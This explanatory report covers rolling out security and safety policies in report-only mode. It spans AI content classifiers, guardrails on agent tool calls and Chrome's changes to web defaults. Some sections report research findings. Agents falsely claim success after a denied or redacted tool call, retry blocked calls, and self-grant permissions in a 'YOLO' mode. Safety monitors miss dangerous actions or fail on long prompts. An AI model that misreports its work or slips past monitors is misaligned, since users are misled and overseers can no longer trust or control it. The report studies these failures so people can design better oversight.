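If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio is about 1,000, so one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. An operator who copies these weights for traffic with a different base rate would change how many false alarms a miss counts for, perhaps without realising it.

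### Published measurements on real traffic

Few developers have published error rates for real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest report-only figure in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from testing Anthropic's newer classifiers in shadow mode. Anthropic's undated engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for recorded tool calls.

| System | Result | Sample | Report-only on live traffic? |
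|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons classifiers | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, published January 2025 | No, offline test |
| Newer classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% of queries flagged | Production traffic, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff, undated | No, scored as a dataset |
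| Claude Code auto mode | 17% of dangerous actions missed | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, undated | No, scored as a dataset |
| Gemini cyberattack probe | 0.7% of ordinary requests flagged | Coding prompts, including real user traffic, published January 2026 | No, offline test |

The 0.05% is a flag rate, because nobody labelled the flags as correct or incorrect. False positives can't outnumber flags, and almost all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, which the researchers tested separately by paying people to attack the system.

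The newer system may well refuse less than the earlier one, but Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of 0.05% with 0.38% can't show by how much, because the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure counts conversations, which may contain many queries, and is an increase over the refusals of the same model without classifiers. It also rests on only about 19 extra refusals. In addition, the newer classifiers covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the earlier ones did not.

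The definition of forbidden content can matter as much as the threshold. An early prototype, which Sharma and colleagues tuned to resist attacks, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Their improved method cut this to about 1.74% with rules like the prototype's. With rules limited to chemical weapons, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

The newer system uses two classifiers in sequence. A probe that needs little compute scored every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a classifier that needs more, and the final score combined both results. An operator who copies this design has two thresholds to test. The second classifier never scores the exchanges that the probe clears, so the log should record the probe's scores as well.

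Claude Code's auto mode also has two stages, but each outputs a yes or no instead of a score. Anthropic adjusts strictness through the wording of their instructions, and instructs the first stage to err on the side of blocking. On its own, that stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage rechecks only the actions the first one flagged. Adding it cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, the same trade-off as raising a threshold.

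With only 52 dangerous actions, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harm that everyone overlooked. Miss rates can vary widely with the sample. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* on besthub.dev reports that an outside test on 128 constructed scenarios found that auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions.

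The 0.4% false-positive rate applies to each call, so the chance of a wrongful block grows with the length of the session. If errors were independent, a session with 200 calls would have a 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%, chance of at least one. The payroll company Gusto reports classifier denials in about 10% of its auto-mode sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but the figure doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. Under the same assumption of independence, a 0.4% false-positive rate would produce mistaken denials in about 10% of sessions with 26 calls.

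### Annotate-only content filters

Some content filters sort text into a few levels instead of giving the operator a numerical score. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the older version of its Foundry portal, describes four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. By default, the filters block content rated medium or high in the violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm categories.

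Microsoft's version of report-only mode, "Annotate only", returns the filter's labels to the application. Customers need Microsoft's approval to use it for the four main categories. Only managed customers may apply, and Microsoft says it isn't currently possible to become one. Customers don't need approval to use it for some other filters, such as the one that detects attempts to override a model's instructions.

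Customers without approval can still test a stricter threshold, because Microsoft provides annotations even for levels the filter doesn't block. Under the default setting, they can count the requests labelled "low" to see how many more a stricter filter would block. They could then enforce the stricter filter on a small share of text requests, because an application can choose a filter configuration for each one.

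Google's equivalent is part of Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that administrators can choose between "Inspect only" and "Inspect and block violations" for requests to Gemini models, and set a confidence level for each content filter. Logging is a separate setting, so an administrator who selects "Inspect only" without turning it on will have no record of the prompts and results to study. Model Armor templates default to blocking if nobody specifies a mode, according to a beta reference page from Google Cloud.

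Levels are easier to configure than scores, but they hide differences within a level. If half the messages marked "medium" are real threats and the other half are complaints about kitchen knives, the operator can't place a threshold between them.

### When a threshold goes out of date

A threshold that worked during the observation window may stop working when the traffic changes, even if only the length of requests changes. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes using short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (pieces of words). One probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.88% to 43.97%. Another's miss rate rose from 9.98% to 87.88%, while its false positives stayed near zero. An operator who monitored only complaints about wrongful blocks would have missed the second probe's failure.

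The probe the researchers selected for further work was much more stable. It flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 1.23% of long ones, but 6.71% of harmless questions about computer security. A company that opened its AI system to security professionals could therefore see almost ten times as many false alarms per request with the same probe and threshold. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that their classifiers' false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

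Replacing the protected model can shift the scores too. A probe reads the model's internal activity, so a new model needs a new probe and a new threshold. Scores from classifiers that evaluate responses can also shift, because the new model may word its answers differently.

Anthropic's figures suggest that testing a threshold on a public dataset can't replace testing it on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The systems protected different Claude models, so differences between their users may explain some of the gap between the two production rates.

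Precision changes with the base rate of harmful requests, even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same. In the example with 1,000,000 requests, precision is 8% when 100 are harmful. It falls below 1% if only 10 are harmful and rises to 47% if an attack brings the number to 1,000. A seasonal change can also raise the false-positive rate. After the holidays, for instance, the retailer may receive many more angry messages about broken gifts, some of which will sound like threats.

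The operator should keep recording scores after enforcement begins, broken down by model version, customer group and request length. A sudden change in the distribution is a reason to label a new sample. A stable distribution is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the classifier would give low scores to a new kind of harm it doesn't recognise, making those requests hard to distinguish from harmless ones. When the operator switches to another model, running the classifier in log-only mode on the new traffic first is safer than relying on the old threshold immediately.

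## What observation cannot show about enforcement

In report-only mode, every violation succeeds, and what happens next depends on that success. The instalment script loads, and the customer chooses a payment plan. The support agent issues the $2,000 refund and moves on to the customer's next question. Enforcement would block both the script and the refund, and the page and the agent would then do something else. The log can't show what they would do, however long the observation period, because it never happened.

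### Scripts that load other scripts

Suppose the instalment script loads a repayment calculator and an identity check from two other companies' servers. The candidate policy allows none of the three, so in report-only mode the shop's owner receives three violation reports. If the owner enforces the policy, the browser blocks the instalment script, never requests the calculator or the identity check, and reports one violation. The shop has one broken feature, and the other two reports stop although nobody has repaired anything.

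The reports about B and C may name A as the file that caused them. An owner who overlooks this might allow only A. Customers would then choose the instalment option and get stuck at the identity check, which is arguably worse than not seeing the option.

By contrast, an enforced policy that already blocks A hides the violations from B and C. The candidate policy running beside it reports A, but the browser never reaches B or C. If the owner then allows A in both policies and immediately enforces the candidate, the browser will block B and C without anyone having seen a report about them. Unblocking a script is therefore a reason to run the candidate in report-only mode again before enforcing it.

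Blocking can also trigger behaviour that didn't occur in report-only mode. Many pages contain fallback code that loads a second copy of a script from a backup server if the first copy fails. In report-only mode the first copy still loads, so the backup server doesn't appear in the reports. After enforcement, the browser may block the backup too, or the policy may allow it and the feature will keep working, even though someone reading the log would have expected it to break.

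Scripts that the policy allows can break as well. If the shop's own basket script calls a function that A was supposed to define, the call raises an error and the rest of the basket script may not run. The log doesn't list the basket script because it never violated the policy.

### Violation counts and harm to users

Suppose the candidate policy would also block a script that collects visitor statistics. That script is on every page, so it causes a million reports a month, while the instalment script causes 100. Blocking the statistics script would inconvenience the site's owner, but customers wouldn't notice. If blocking the instalment script made 60 of its 100 customers give up on orders averaging $400, the site would lose $24,000 in sales.

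The harm from a block depends on three things:

```
harm = sessions affected × share that fail because of the block
       × cost of each failure
```

Violation reports help estimate only the first. To estimate the second, somebody has to block the script and see what customers do. Estimating the third requires knowledge of the business, and some costs appear late. For example, if the policy blocked a background fraud check, checkouts would still go smoothly, but the losses would appear weeks later.

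### What an agent does after a denial

An agent has more ways to respond to a block than a web page does. If the gateway denies the $2,000 refund, the agent may ask a manager for permission, repeat the call, look for another tool, give up, or tell the customer that the money is on its way.

Operators can influence this choice. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe an access-control framework that blocks an agent's access to protected resources unless somebody has explicitly permitted it. They expect denials in normal use, and offer four modes that the operator sets in the agent's standing instructions:

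| Mode | After a denial |
|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission and, if it can, says exactly what access the framework denied. |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to do the task without the resource, or asks how to proceed. |
| Infer | A language model drafts the missing permission, and the user decides whether to grant it. |
| YOLO | A language model drafts and grants the permission, and the agent retries until it gets access. |

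The policy returns the same first denial in all four modes, but the consequences differ greatly. With "Ask", the refund takes a manager a minute. With "Skip", the customer may end up with store credit. Sharma and Grossman call YOLO insecure except that it leaves a record, and consider it suitable for auditing or for measuring how often an agent could have continued without help. YOLO is close to report-only mode, except that the agent encounters the denial.

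There is some evidence of how agents respond to denials. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks every tool call against formal rules. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. When the program reported only that it hadn't executed a call, agents repeated the call and were denied again after 30% of denials. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, the share fell to 22%.

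With the hint, agents met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of denied actions, compared with 5.5% without it. Both figures are low, partly because agents had no legitimate way to remedy many of the denials. Of the 1,613 denials, 344 concerned actions that the agent had already carried out or was never allowed to take.

Retries also make denials hard to compare with the decision flips in a report-only log. With bare denials, one of the five models made 271 blocked calls while attempting only 141 different actions. In report-only mode the first attempt goes through, so the agent has no reason to repeat it. If an operator sees twice as many denials under enforcement as flips in the log, counting distinct actions can show whether retries explain the difference.

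When a policy blocks an agent, a person sometimes has to finish the task. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the agent's first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The agent retried without telling the customer, and the policy blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then passed the customer to a member of staff. The block is defensible, since a retry may differ from what the customer approved. But in report-only mode the retry might well have succeeded, and the log would have had no record of the extra work that enforcement creates for staff.

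The response also varies between models. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refuses when it has no useful result, instead of returning irrelevant passages. With this tool, three of the agents declined to answer 83.7% of unanswerable questions on average, up from 24.4%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 barely changed, from 1.4% to 3.2%. Although a failed search differs from a denied permission, the gap is large enough that an operator who changes models should test denials again, even if the new model makes the same calls.

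### False reports of success

An agent that reports success after a denial is especially troublesome, because the customer doesn't know anything went wrong. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models a user's request together with a record of a failed tool call, such as a missing attachment or a denied permission. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed success without evidence.

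Most of these claims came in response to prompts that pushed for them. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers and near zero when the prompt was neutral. Requiring every response to include its status, evidence, limitation and next action cut the overall rate to 0.8%.

A model's response to a block can also depend on the form the block takes. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) compared tools that returned an explicit error with tools that reported success but supplied an unusable value. Under a typical company's instructions, the main model tested gave no dishonest answers after an explicit error. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the model's answers were dishonest. In those answers, it either presented a value as real or blamed an invented restriction.

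This is a practical concern because some guardrails redact text instead of refusing a request. An operator can't discover the problem in report-only mode, because the agent still receives the original text. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old. Newer models may do better, but stating plainly that something was blocked has little downside.

### Accurate verdicts on a fixed recording

There is good evidence that a log can record a policy's verdicts accurately. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) built a check that uses facts hidden from the agent, such as which files only the personnel department may read. They applied it to recorded runs and also simulated checking each call just before it ran. The two methods agreed on all 2,975 tool calls in 1,134 runs.

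The agreement follows from the design, because the check is deterministic and always gives the same verdict for the same call and session history. Sankar and colleagues' rules are also deterministic, and a replay of their guarded τ²-bench runs reproduced all 7,720 original verdicts. A check that relies on a language model might be less consistent.

Wu and Gong's simulation replayed fixed recordings, so a block didn't change anything that came later. Like any replay, it can't show what an agent would have done if the check had actually stopped it.

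Sankar and colleagues' tests show that a recording made without enforcement is not always a reliable guide to a run with it. They used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents that also includes harmless tasks, and ran each task with and without enforcement, from the same starting state and with settings that removed deliberate randomness. Each pair of runs should therefore have been identical up to the first call that the guard stopped, but only 82.8% of the pairs they compared matched exactly up to that point.

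After that point, one denial can cause many later failures. In DTap's medical tasks, the guard blocked agents from registering patients, and most of the later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist. In report-only mode, the registration would have succeeded, so the log would have contained the first violation but not the later failures. In the web example, by contrast, blocking A made two violations disappear.

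*NOMOS* describes a worse case, which its checks caught before anyone enforced the rule. A draft rule for a shop's agent blocked certain tools, including the two that look up a customer's identity, until the customer had been authenticated. Enforcing it would have stopped every conversation from accomplishing anything. In report-only mode, the lookup would have succeeded and the rest of the conversation would have looked normal, so an operator who divided violations by total calls could have mistaken the rule for a minor nuisance.

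### Task success with and without enforcement

Several recent experiments have measured how enforcement affects the share of tasks that agents complete. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline part of τ²-bench and added four rules that check the database before an agent changes a booking.

| Experiment | Success without enforcement | Success with enforcement |
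|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, τ²-bench, bare denial | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, τ²-bench, denial with rule and hint | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, DTap's harmless tasks, permission to read only | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline tasks, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline tasks, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The 1.8-point loss with hints could easily be chance, but it combines a fall of 7.9 points in the shop's tasks with gains of about 2.5 points in each of the other two domains. Success collapsed on DTap because the guard granted no permission to write anything, and many harmless tasks required it. In the phone company's tasks, which rarely required writing, success stayed at about 75%.

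Enforcement raised success in Reddy and colleagues' experiment because the airline's tools accept any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. A forbidden change leaves the database wrong, and the benchmark then marks the task as failed. Blocking a mistaken cancellation gives the agent a chance to do the task properly. The gain for GPT-4o mini recurred in a second set of 750 runs, but the gain for GPT-5.2 has not been replicated and could be much smaller.

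Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a rule blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. One rule was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but another was right only 5% of the time, so a good overall result can hide a bad rule.

The wording of a policy can matter more than the software that enforces it. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the same engine ran two policies on AgentDojo, and agents completed 62.5% of harmless tasks under one and 33.2% under the other. *Sapien* (2026), which has a model write a policy for each task, gives some reasons why policies fail. The model can't see the environment the agent will work in, so it makes wrong assumptions about the data or leaves out a tool the agent needs for reading.

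These are all benchmark results, mostly with simulated users, and the sizes of the effects won't carry over to a real retailer. But the effects go in both directions, and an operator couldn't have predicted which way they would go from a count of violations. To find out, the operator has to block something and measure what happens.

### Blocking in a test environment

The safest place to test enforcement is a copy of the system that no customer uses. The shop's owner can enforce the candidate policy on a private copy of the site and try to pay in instalments, which reveals the fallback script and the broken basket. The retailer can give its agent the same set of refund requests with and without the new limit and compare the results.

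A test environment also runs the enforcement software, which report-only mode may not do. When a policy requires a person to approve an action, the software has to pause the agent, record the decision and resume. Deng, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) by starting twice from the same state. They approved the action once and rejected it once, then checked what had changed.

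In tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, half of 672 approved actions never happened because the software recorded the approval but didn't resume the paused step. The tests concentrated on particular kinds of pause, so they don't measure how often this failure occurs in ordinary use. Among 59 comparable public workflows for n8n, an automation tool, four carried out the action after the reviewer chose "Reject".

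One run of each task is not enough, because agents and simulated customers vary by chance. The largest model that Sankar and colleagues tested completed 43 τ²-bench tasks in the run with bare denials but failed them in the run with hints. In 35 of those tasks, the agent never received a denial in the run with hints, so the hints can't have caused the difference.

Nobody at the shop would think of testing the forgotten instalment script, so the violation log should supply some of the test cases.

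### Partial enforcement with a comparison group

Partial enforcement exposes the policy to real users while limiting the number it can harm. To learn the most from it, the operator randomly assigns customers to either enforcement or report-only mode and runs both groups at the same time. Each customer should stay in one group, since someone who could switch might retry until the refund went through.

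The operator also has to define success before starting, using the retailer's records rather than the agent's closing message. If some large refunds break the retailer's rules, denying one of those should count as a success. Conversations that end without a result should usually count as failures. Sankar and colleagues left such runs out of their DTap percentages (1,832 with enforcement and 1,336 without), so the two groups may have differed in ways the percentages don't show.

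Suppose the retailer tests its $1,000 refund limit on 20,000 customers and counts each customer's first conversation:

| Conversations | Successful in report-only group | Successful in enforced group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,000 of 10,000 (90.0%) | 8,900 of 10,000 (89.0%) | −1.0 points |
| With a violation | 170 of 200 (85%) | 74 of 200 (37%) | −48 points |
| Without a violation | 8,830 of 9,800 (90.1%) | 8,826 of 9,800 (90.1%) | almost none |

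The first row alone gives an imprecise estimate. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.15 points to a loss of 1.85, because thousands of conversations unrelated to large refunds add random variation.

The second row is much more informative, and the operator can calculate it only because the comparison group is in report-only mode. Until the first violation, the policy has had no effect on either group, so conversations with at least one violation are comparable across the two groups. In these conversations, the loss is between about 40 and 56 points. They make up 2% of all conversations, so the overall loss is between 0.8 and 1.1 points. The third row is a check, because a large difference there would suggest a fault in the assignment or an effect that the log doesn't capture.

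The example also shows that a violation count can be much higher than the number of failures enforcement causes. The report-only log would have recorded violations in 200 conversations, but enforcement caused only about 96 of them to fail. Another 30 would have failed anyway, and in the other 74 the customer got a good result despite the denial, perhaps because a manager approved the refund.

The shop's owner can do the same by sending the enforced header to a random 5% of customers and comparing completed checkouts, much as browser makers try a new default on a small share of their users. However, each group needs roughly 15,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the overall rate from 90% to 89%. The test can also miss rare failures. If 5,000 customers have the enforced policy and none has trouble, the 3/n bound still allows for a failure that affects one customer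 in 1,700.

### Rollback and reports from users

Fast rollback limits how long a mistake lasts. Suppose the retailer handles 1,000 conversations an hour, a new policy causes one extra failure in 100, and the operator takes four hours to notice and reverse it. Enforcing the policy for all customers would cause about 40 extra failures in that time, while enforcing it for 5% of customers would cause about two.

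Reversing the policy doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. A customer whose payment failed may have bought elsewhere. An agent may have cancelled an order before the policy stopped it from placing the replacement, leaving the customer with neither. Operators should therefore keep a list of denied actions so that staff can complete the legitimate ones. On the web, a page that is already open keeps the policy it loaded with, and a cached copy may still carry the old header, so the site owner should test how long a rollback takes.

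Users can report breakage that no log records, such as the basket script that failed although the policy allowed it. A report is far more useful if it identifies what caused the block. AC4A's dashboard shows users which permission was missing after a denial, and the agent in the *NOMOS* booking case gave staff the name of the rule that had stopped it. The shop could put a "Report a problem" link on its checkout page and attach the policy's version and any recent violations to each report.

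Complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because many customers leave without complaining and others don't realise that a new policy is to blame. Complaints also depend on the agent telling customers the truth. A customer whose agent wrongly promises a $2,000 refund has nothing to complain about until the money fails to arrive, which may be weeks after the operator has judged the trial a success. The operator can catch such errors earlier by comparing the agent's promises with the payment records every day during the trial.

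## How browser makers change a default for every site

When a report reveals a forgotten script, the owner of the online shop can fix the page or amend the policy, but a browser maker that wants a stricter default for the whole web can't fix the sites that rely on the old one. Many site owners don't read reports, and some sites no longer have anyone maintaining them.

Chromium's *Blink principles of web compatibility* (2017), the guidance for engineers who change Chrome's engine, estimates that people view about 771 billion pages a month in Chrome. Chromium's engineers still make breaking changes fairly often. Between April 2013 and March 2017, they analysed more than 200 proposals for such changes and approved some version of about 85%.

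### Counting use

The first tool is a usage counter. When a page uses a feature that has a counter, Chrome records this for the page load and adds it to anonymous totals. Browser makers divide the feature's total by all page loads to get the share that use it. A site owner can't calculate this share from violation reports alone, because they don't include the total number of page loads. According to Chromium's *Web compat analysis tools*, a new counter needs at least a couple of weeks to produce useful data and several months to reach most users.

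The published guidance gives rules of thumb for reading the result. The last column below applies them to 771 billion page views:

| Share of page views affected | Chromium's description | Page views a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Large | 771 million |
| 0.001% | Small but non-trivial | 7.7 million |
| Below about 0.00001% | Generally trivial | Under 77,000 |

Even at the "trivial" threshold, somebody would load an affected page about every 34 seconds.

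These shares are only meaningful per page view, because a typical page view involves around 100 network requests. If one failed request is enough to make a page unusable, a change that breaks 0.0001% of requests disables 1 page view in 10,000, which is ten times the "small but non-trivial" level.

### Why use is not breakage

A count of how often pages use a feature doesn't show whether they would fail without it. The counter for one old property of keyboard events was useless because popular code copied every property of every event, whether or not anything needed it. In another case, more than 0.01% of page views used a way of embedding images that Chrome's developers wanted to remove. After some sites made important fixes, the main effect of the removal was that pages lost a minor icon, and nobody reported a problem for at least three releases.

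Underestimating the harm from a change is more dangerous than overestimating it. Chrome's engineers once removed support for a kind of file address in embedded frames without any warning period, because its usage was 0.0000008%, or about 6,000 page views a month. The removal severely disrupted customers who ran Chrome on kiosks (computers locked to one application), and Chrome's engineers had to restore the feature for them.

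Usage counters are especially unreliable for companies, which often turn off usage statistics. They also miss users in China, where Google's servers are blocked, and users of other browsers built on Chromium. An application that stays on one page all day may count as a single page view, however much someone uses it.

Engineers can partly compensate by reading the code of affected sites. The HTTP Archive, a database built by a crawler that visits popular home pages, lets them search for a feature and sort a sample of the results by severity. Chromium treats use on more than 0.01% of sites as a moderate risk and use on less than 0.001% as a low one. But the crawler records only what happens as a home page loads, so it would not reach the shop's checkout.

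The guidance also allows breakage above the thresholds when a change substantially improves security. For example, Chrome blocked pages from sending the whole browser window to a `data:` address, although this accounted for 0.05% of all navigations, because criminals were using the technique for phishing.

### Warnings and deprecation reports

Once engineers plan to remove a feature, Chrome usually prints a warning in the developer console for at least one release. It can also send sites that rely on the feature a deprecation report, using the same delivery system as CSP reports.

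Both depend on somebody looking. A site receives deprecation reports only if it has set up an address for them. If the shop embeds another company's payment form in a frame, reports about the form go to the address the frame specifies, not to the shop's owner.

In March 2014, Chromium's engineers deprecated features only when usage was below about 0.03%, partly because they expected developers to stop taking warnings seriously if there were too many (Jägenstedt, 2014, *Criteria for deprecation vs. removal*).

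Chrome's experience suggests that sites respond faster to breakage than to warnings. A bug in hammer.js, a popular library, was going to stop many mobile sites from scrolling when Chrome added a new touch feature. Chrome's engineers contacted individual sites, with almost no effect, and then helped the library's maintainers publish a simple guide that was easy to find by web search. Almost all the affected sites had a fix within a week of the feature reaching ordinary users.

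### Enforcement with a way back

A warning-only phase is report-only mode in which the browser maker, rather than the site, sets the policy. Partial enforcement comes next, usually starting in Chrome's test versions (Canary, Dev and Beta). According to the guidance, engineers should expect about 100 times as much trouble in the stable version, which most people use, as early bug reports suggest. A lack of bug reports from Beta is limited evidence that a change is safe, because companies rarely use that version.

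Sites that need more time can sometimes join a deprecation trial. The owner registers the site, and Chrome keeps the old behaviour there until a set date. Registration also gives Chrome's engineers a way to contact the owner, but the trial doesn't help owners who never noticed the warnings.

Enterprise settings let a company's administrators restore the old behaviour on the computers they manage. Chrome's developers learned the value of these settings when they blocked pop-ups that pages opened while closing. The change disrupted a major business application, and the customer using it waited eight days for a fix. The developers then added an enterprise setting and made the change again.

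The last step is to delete the old behaviour and the settings that restored it. Before removing a setting, Chrome can check usage counters to see how many managed browsers still rely on it.

### Three attempts to restrict an old default

Chrome used these tools for three large changes, with very different results:

| Change | What it took to keep working | First enforcement in stable Chrome | Result |
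|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies restricted to same-site use by default | A label on each cookie that other sites' pages need | February 2020 | Rolled out to everyone from August 2020 |
| Preflight checks for private networks | New software on each affected device | None | Replaced by a permission prompt in 2025 |
| Removal of third-party cookies | A replacement technology, where one existed | January 2024, for 1% of users | Abandoned |

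### Same-site cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser and receives back with later requests, often to keep a visitor logged in. Chrome used to send a site's cookies even when another site's page made the request. An attacker's page could therefore make a visitor's browser send an online shop a request with the visitor's login cookie.

Under the new default, Chrome doesn't send an unlabelled cookie with most requests that other sites' pages trigger. If a cookie has to work across sites, for example in an embedded payment form, its owner can label it `SameSite=None; Secure` and serve it over an encrypted connection.

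According to Chromium's *SameSite Updates*, Chrome enabled the default for half the users of Canary and Dev in October 2019. It delayed the Beta experiment by one version after feedback from users and companies, then began it on 31 October, again with half the users. Enforcement in stable Chrome started in the week of 17 February 2020 and expanded on 2 and 9 March.

On 3 April 2020, Chrome temporarily rolled back its SameSite cookie changes. Schuh (2020), in *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes*, wrote that most of the web was ready, but that Chrome wanted to keep banking, online groceries, government services and healthcare stable during the pandemic.

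Mike West of Google gave a further reason in an email that Veditz (2020) quotes. He wrote that the default had reached about 50% of stable Chrome and that the team withdrew it because of "some unexpected breakage at a particularly bad time". The two accounts are compatible, because the pandemic made every failure more serious even though it didn't cause the breakage. The breakage was unexpected even though half of Chrome's test users had been running the new default for months, which suggests that they weren't representative of other users.

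Half the users of the test versions kept the new default during the pause. In May, the Chromium Blog post *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020) gave sites about seven weeks' notice, and enforcement resumed on 14 July. By 11 August, Chrome was rolling out the default to all stable users on version 80 or later. The process had taken about 25 weeks, including a pause of more than 14 weeks.

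A temporary exemption made the new default harder to test. Some login systems send the visitor back to the original site with a type of request that the default would have stripped of its cookies, so Chrome kept sending unlabelled cookies with these requests if the cookies were no more than two minutes old. A login could therefore work for a developer who finished it quickly but fail for a customer who spent three minutes looking for a password. Chromium advised developers to test both fast and slow logins and provided a switch that shortened the two minutes to ten seconds.

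Companies could restore the old behaviour for all sites or for a list of them until at least July 2021. For Android apps that display web pages within the app, the new default applied only once developers updated them for Android 12.

### Private networks: were the checks harmless?

A public website can make a visitor's browser send requests to devices on a private network, such as a home router. Attackers have used this to redirect hundreds of thousands of people to malicious servers, according to Rigoudy and Luo, in *Private Network Access*. Chrome's engineers wanted each device to agree before receiving such requests. The check works like this:

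1. A public page asks for something from a private address, such as `192.168.1.1`.
2. Chrome first sends the device a preflight request, which asks whether it accepts requests from that site.
3. The device agrees by including a particular header in its answer.
4. Under enforcement, Chrome sends the real request only if the device agreed. In the warning-only phase, it sends the request anyway and shows a warning if the preflight failed.

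In *Intent to Ship*, Rigoudy (2021) proposed starting with warnings in Chrome 98 and hoped to enforce the check in Chrome 101. One of the engineers who approved the first phase saw a minor risk that some servers might fail to handle the extra requests.

The warning-only phase caused failures. In February 2022, the team withdrew it from Chrome 98 after several problems, mainly a crash in the part of the browser that displays pages. The team tried again in Chrome 102, and Rigoudy told developers that this version shouldn't break anything. On 27 May, a developer replied that it had broken the internal tool his company used to manage customer accounts, and that he was moving his users to other browsers. Rigoudy confirmed the fault, and the team switched the checks off again. The note attached to the code change, Chromium's *[Private Network Access] Disable preflights by default*, refers to anecdotal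 reports that failed preflights made the real requests fail.

The number of people affected is unknown. The risk arose because the private-network check sent an extra message to devices that might never have received one before, and the real request had to wait for the outcome. A report-only CSP, by contrast, sends nothing new to a script's server.

Chrome 104 brought the checks back but limited the delay they could cause. In warning mode, Chrome would wait only 200 milliseconds for an answer, compared with 5 seconds under enforcement, according to Chrome for Developers' *Private Network Access*. The shorter wait made the warnings less accurate, because a device that took one second to return an approval would trigger a warning but pass the enforced check.

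### Private networks: from checks to a prompt

*Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Hao, 2022) proposed enforcement in October 2022. Two of the counters were at 0.1% and 0.2% of page visits, which is large by the published guidance. They counted pages that made at least one request to a private network, whether or not the device would have passed the check.

Rigoudy classified Android websites that accounted for about two-thirds of the traffic and judged only about 7% of that traffic legitimate. Most of the rest looked like fingerprinting, in which a site probes a visitor's network to recognise them later. The classification reduced the estimate of legitimate use to roughly 0.01%.

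Then he looked at desktop computers, where most of the use seemed legitimate, coming from schools, company portals and customer databases. The same counter therefore implied a risk more than ten times as high on desktop as on Android. Rick Byers, another Chromium engineer, hoped that the figure was wrong by "a few orders of magnitude". Before enforcement reached even Beta or 1% of stable users, he wanted evidence that it would visibly break less than 0.001% of page views.

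The team couldn't establish the true number. When they visited affected sites, none showed the behaviour, and most were behind login pages. They suspected that company VPNs, which route employees' traffic through private addresses, made some public sites look private. They also considered sending failure reports to the sites, but the reports would have revealed information about other servers.

Waiting for developers to act on the warnings was unlikely to help. In Rigoudy's experience, usage tends to stagnate or grow until enforcement begins, and Byers replied that "hopeful deprecations" had almost never worked. The people who saw the warnings often couldn't fix the problem, because the device's manufacturer had to update it. One manufacturer wrote that enforcement would affect at least a hundred thousand of its devices, and that some customers needed up to nine months to certify new software.

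Chrome postponed enforcement from version 101 to 109, then 113 and eventually 130. In October 2024, Chrome for Developers' *Private Network Access on hold* announced that Chrome had postponed it again because of "a number of compatibility problems". Chrome already enforced a related rule that stopped unencrypted public pages from contacting private networks at all. But sites could still opt out through a deprecation trial that Chrome had repeatedly extended, as Chrome for Developers' *Private Network Access update* records.

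In June 2025, Chrome replaced the preflight plan with a permission prompt. Visitors, rather than devices, would now decide whether a site could reach the local network (Chrome for Developers, 2025), so old devices no longer needed new software. Chrome 138 let users opt in to the prompt, and Chrome 142 made it the default in October 2025, almost four years after the first proposal.

With the prompt, whether a feature that needs a local connection works depends on the visitor's answer. Box, an online storage company, uses a local connection to open files in desktop programs, and warns that the feature stops working if the visitor refuses. Jamf, which sells software for managing company devices, reports that Chrome also shows the prompt for ordinary cloud services because it mistakes Jamf's secure tunnel for a local network. Administrators can grant the permission in advance if they know which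 sites need it.

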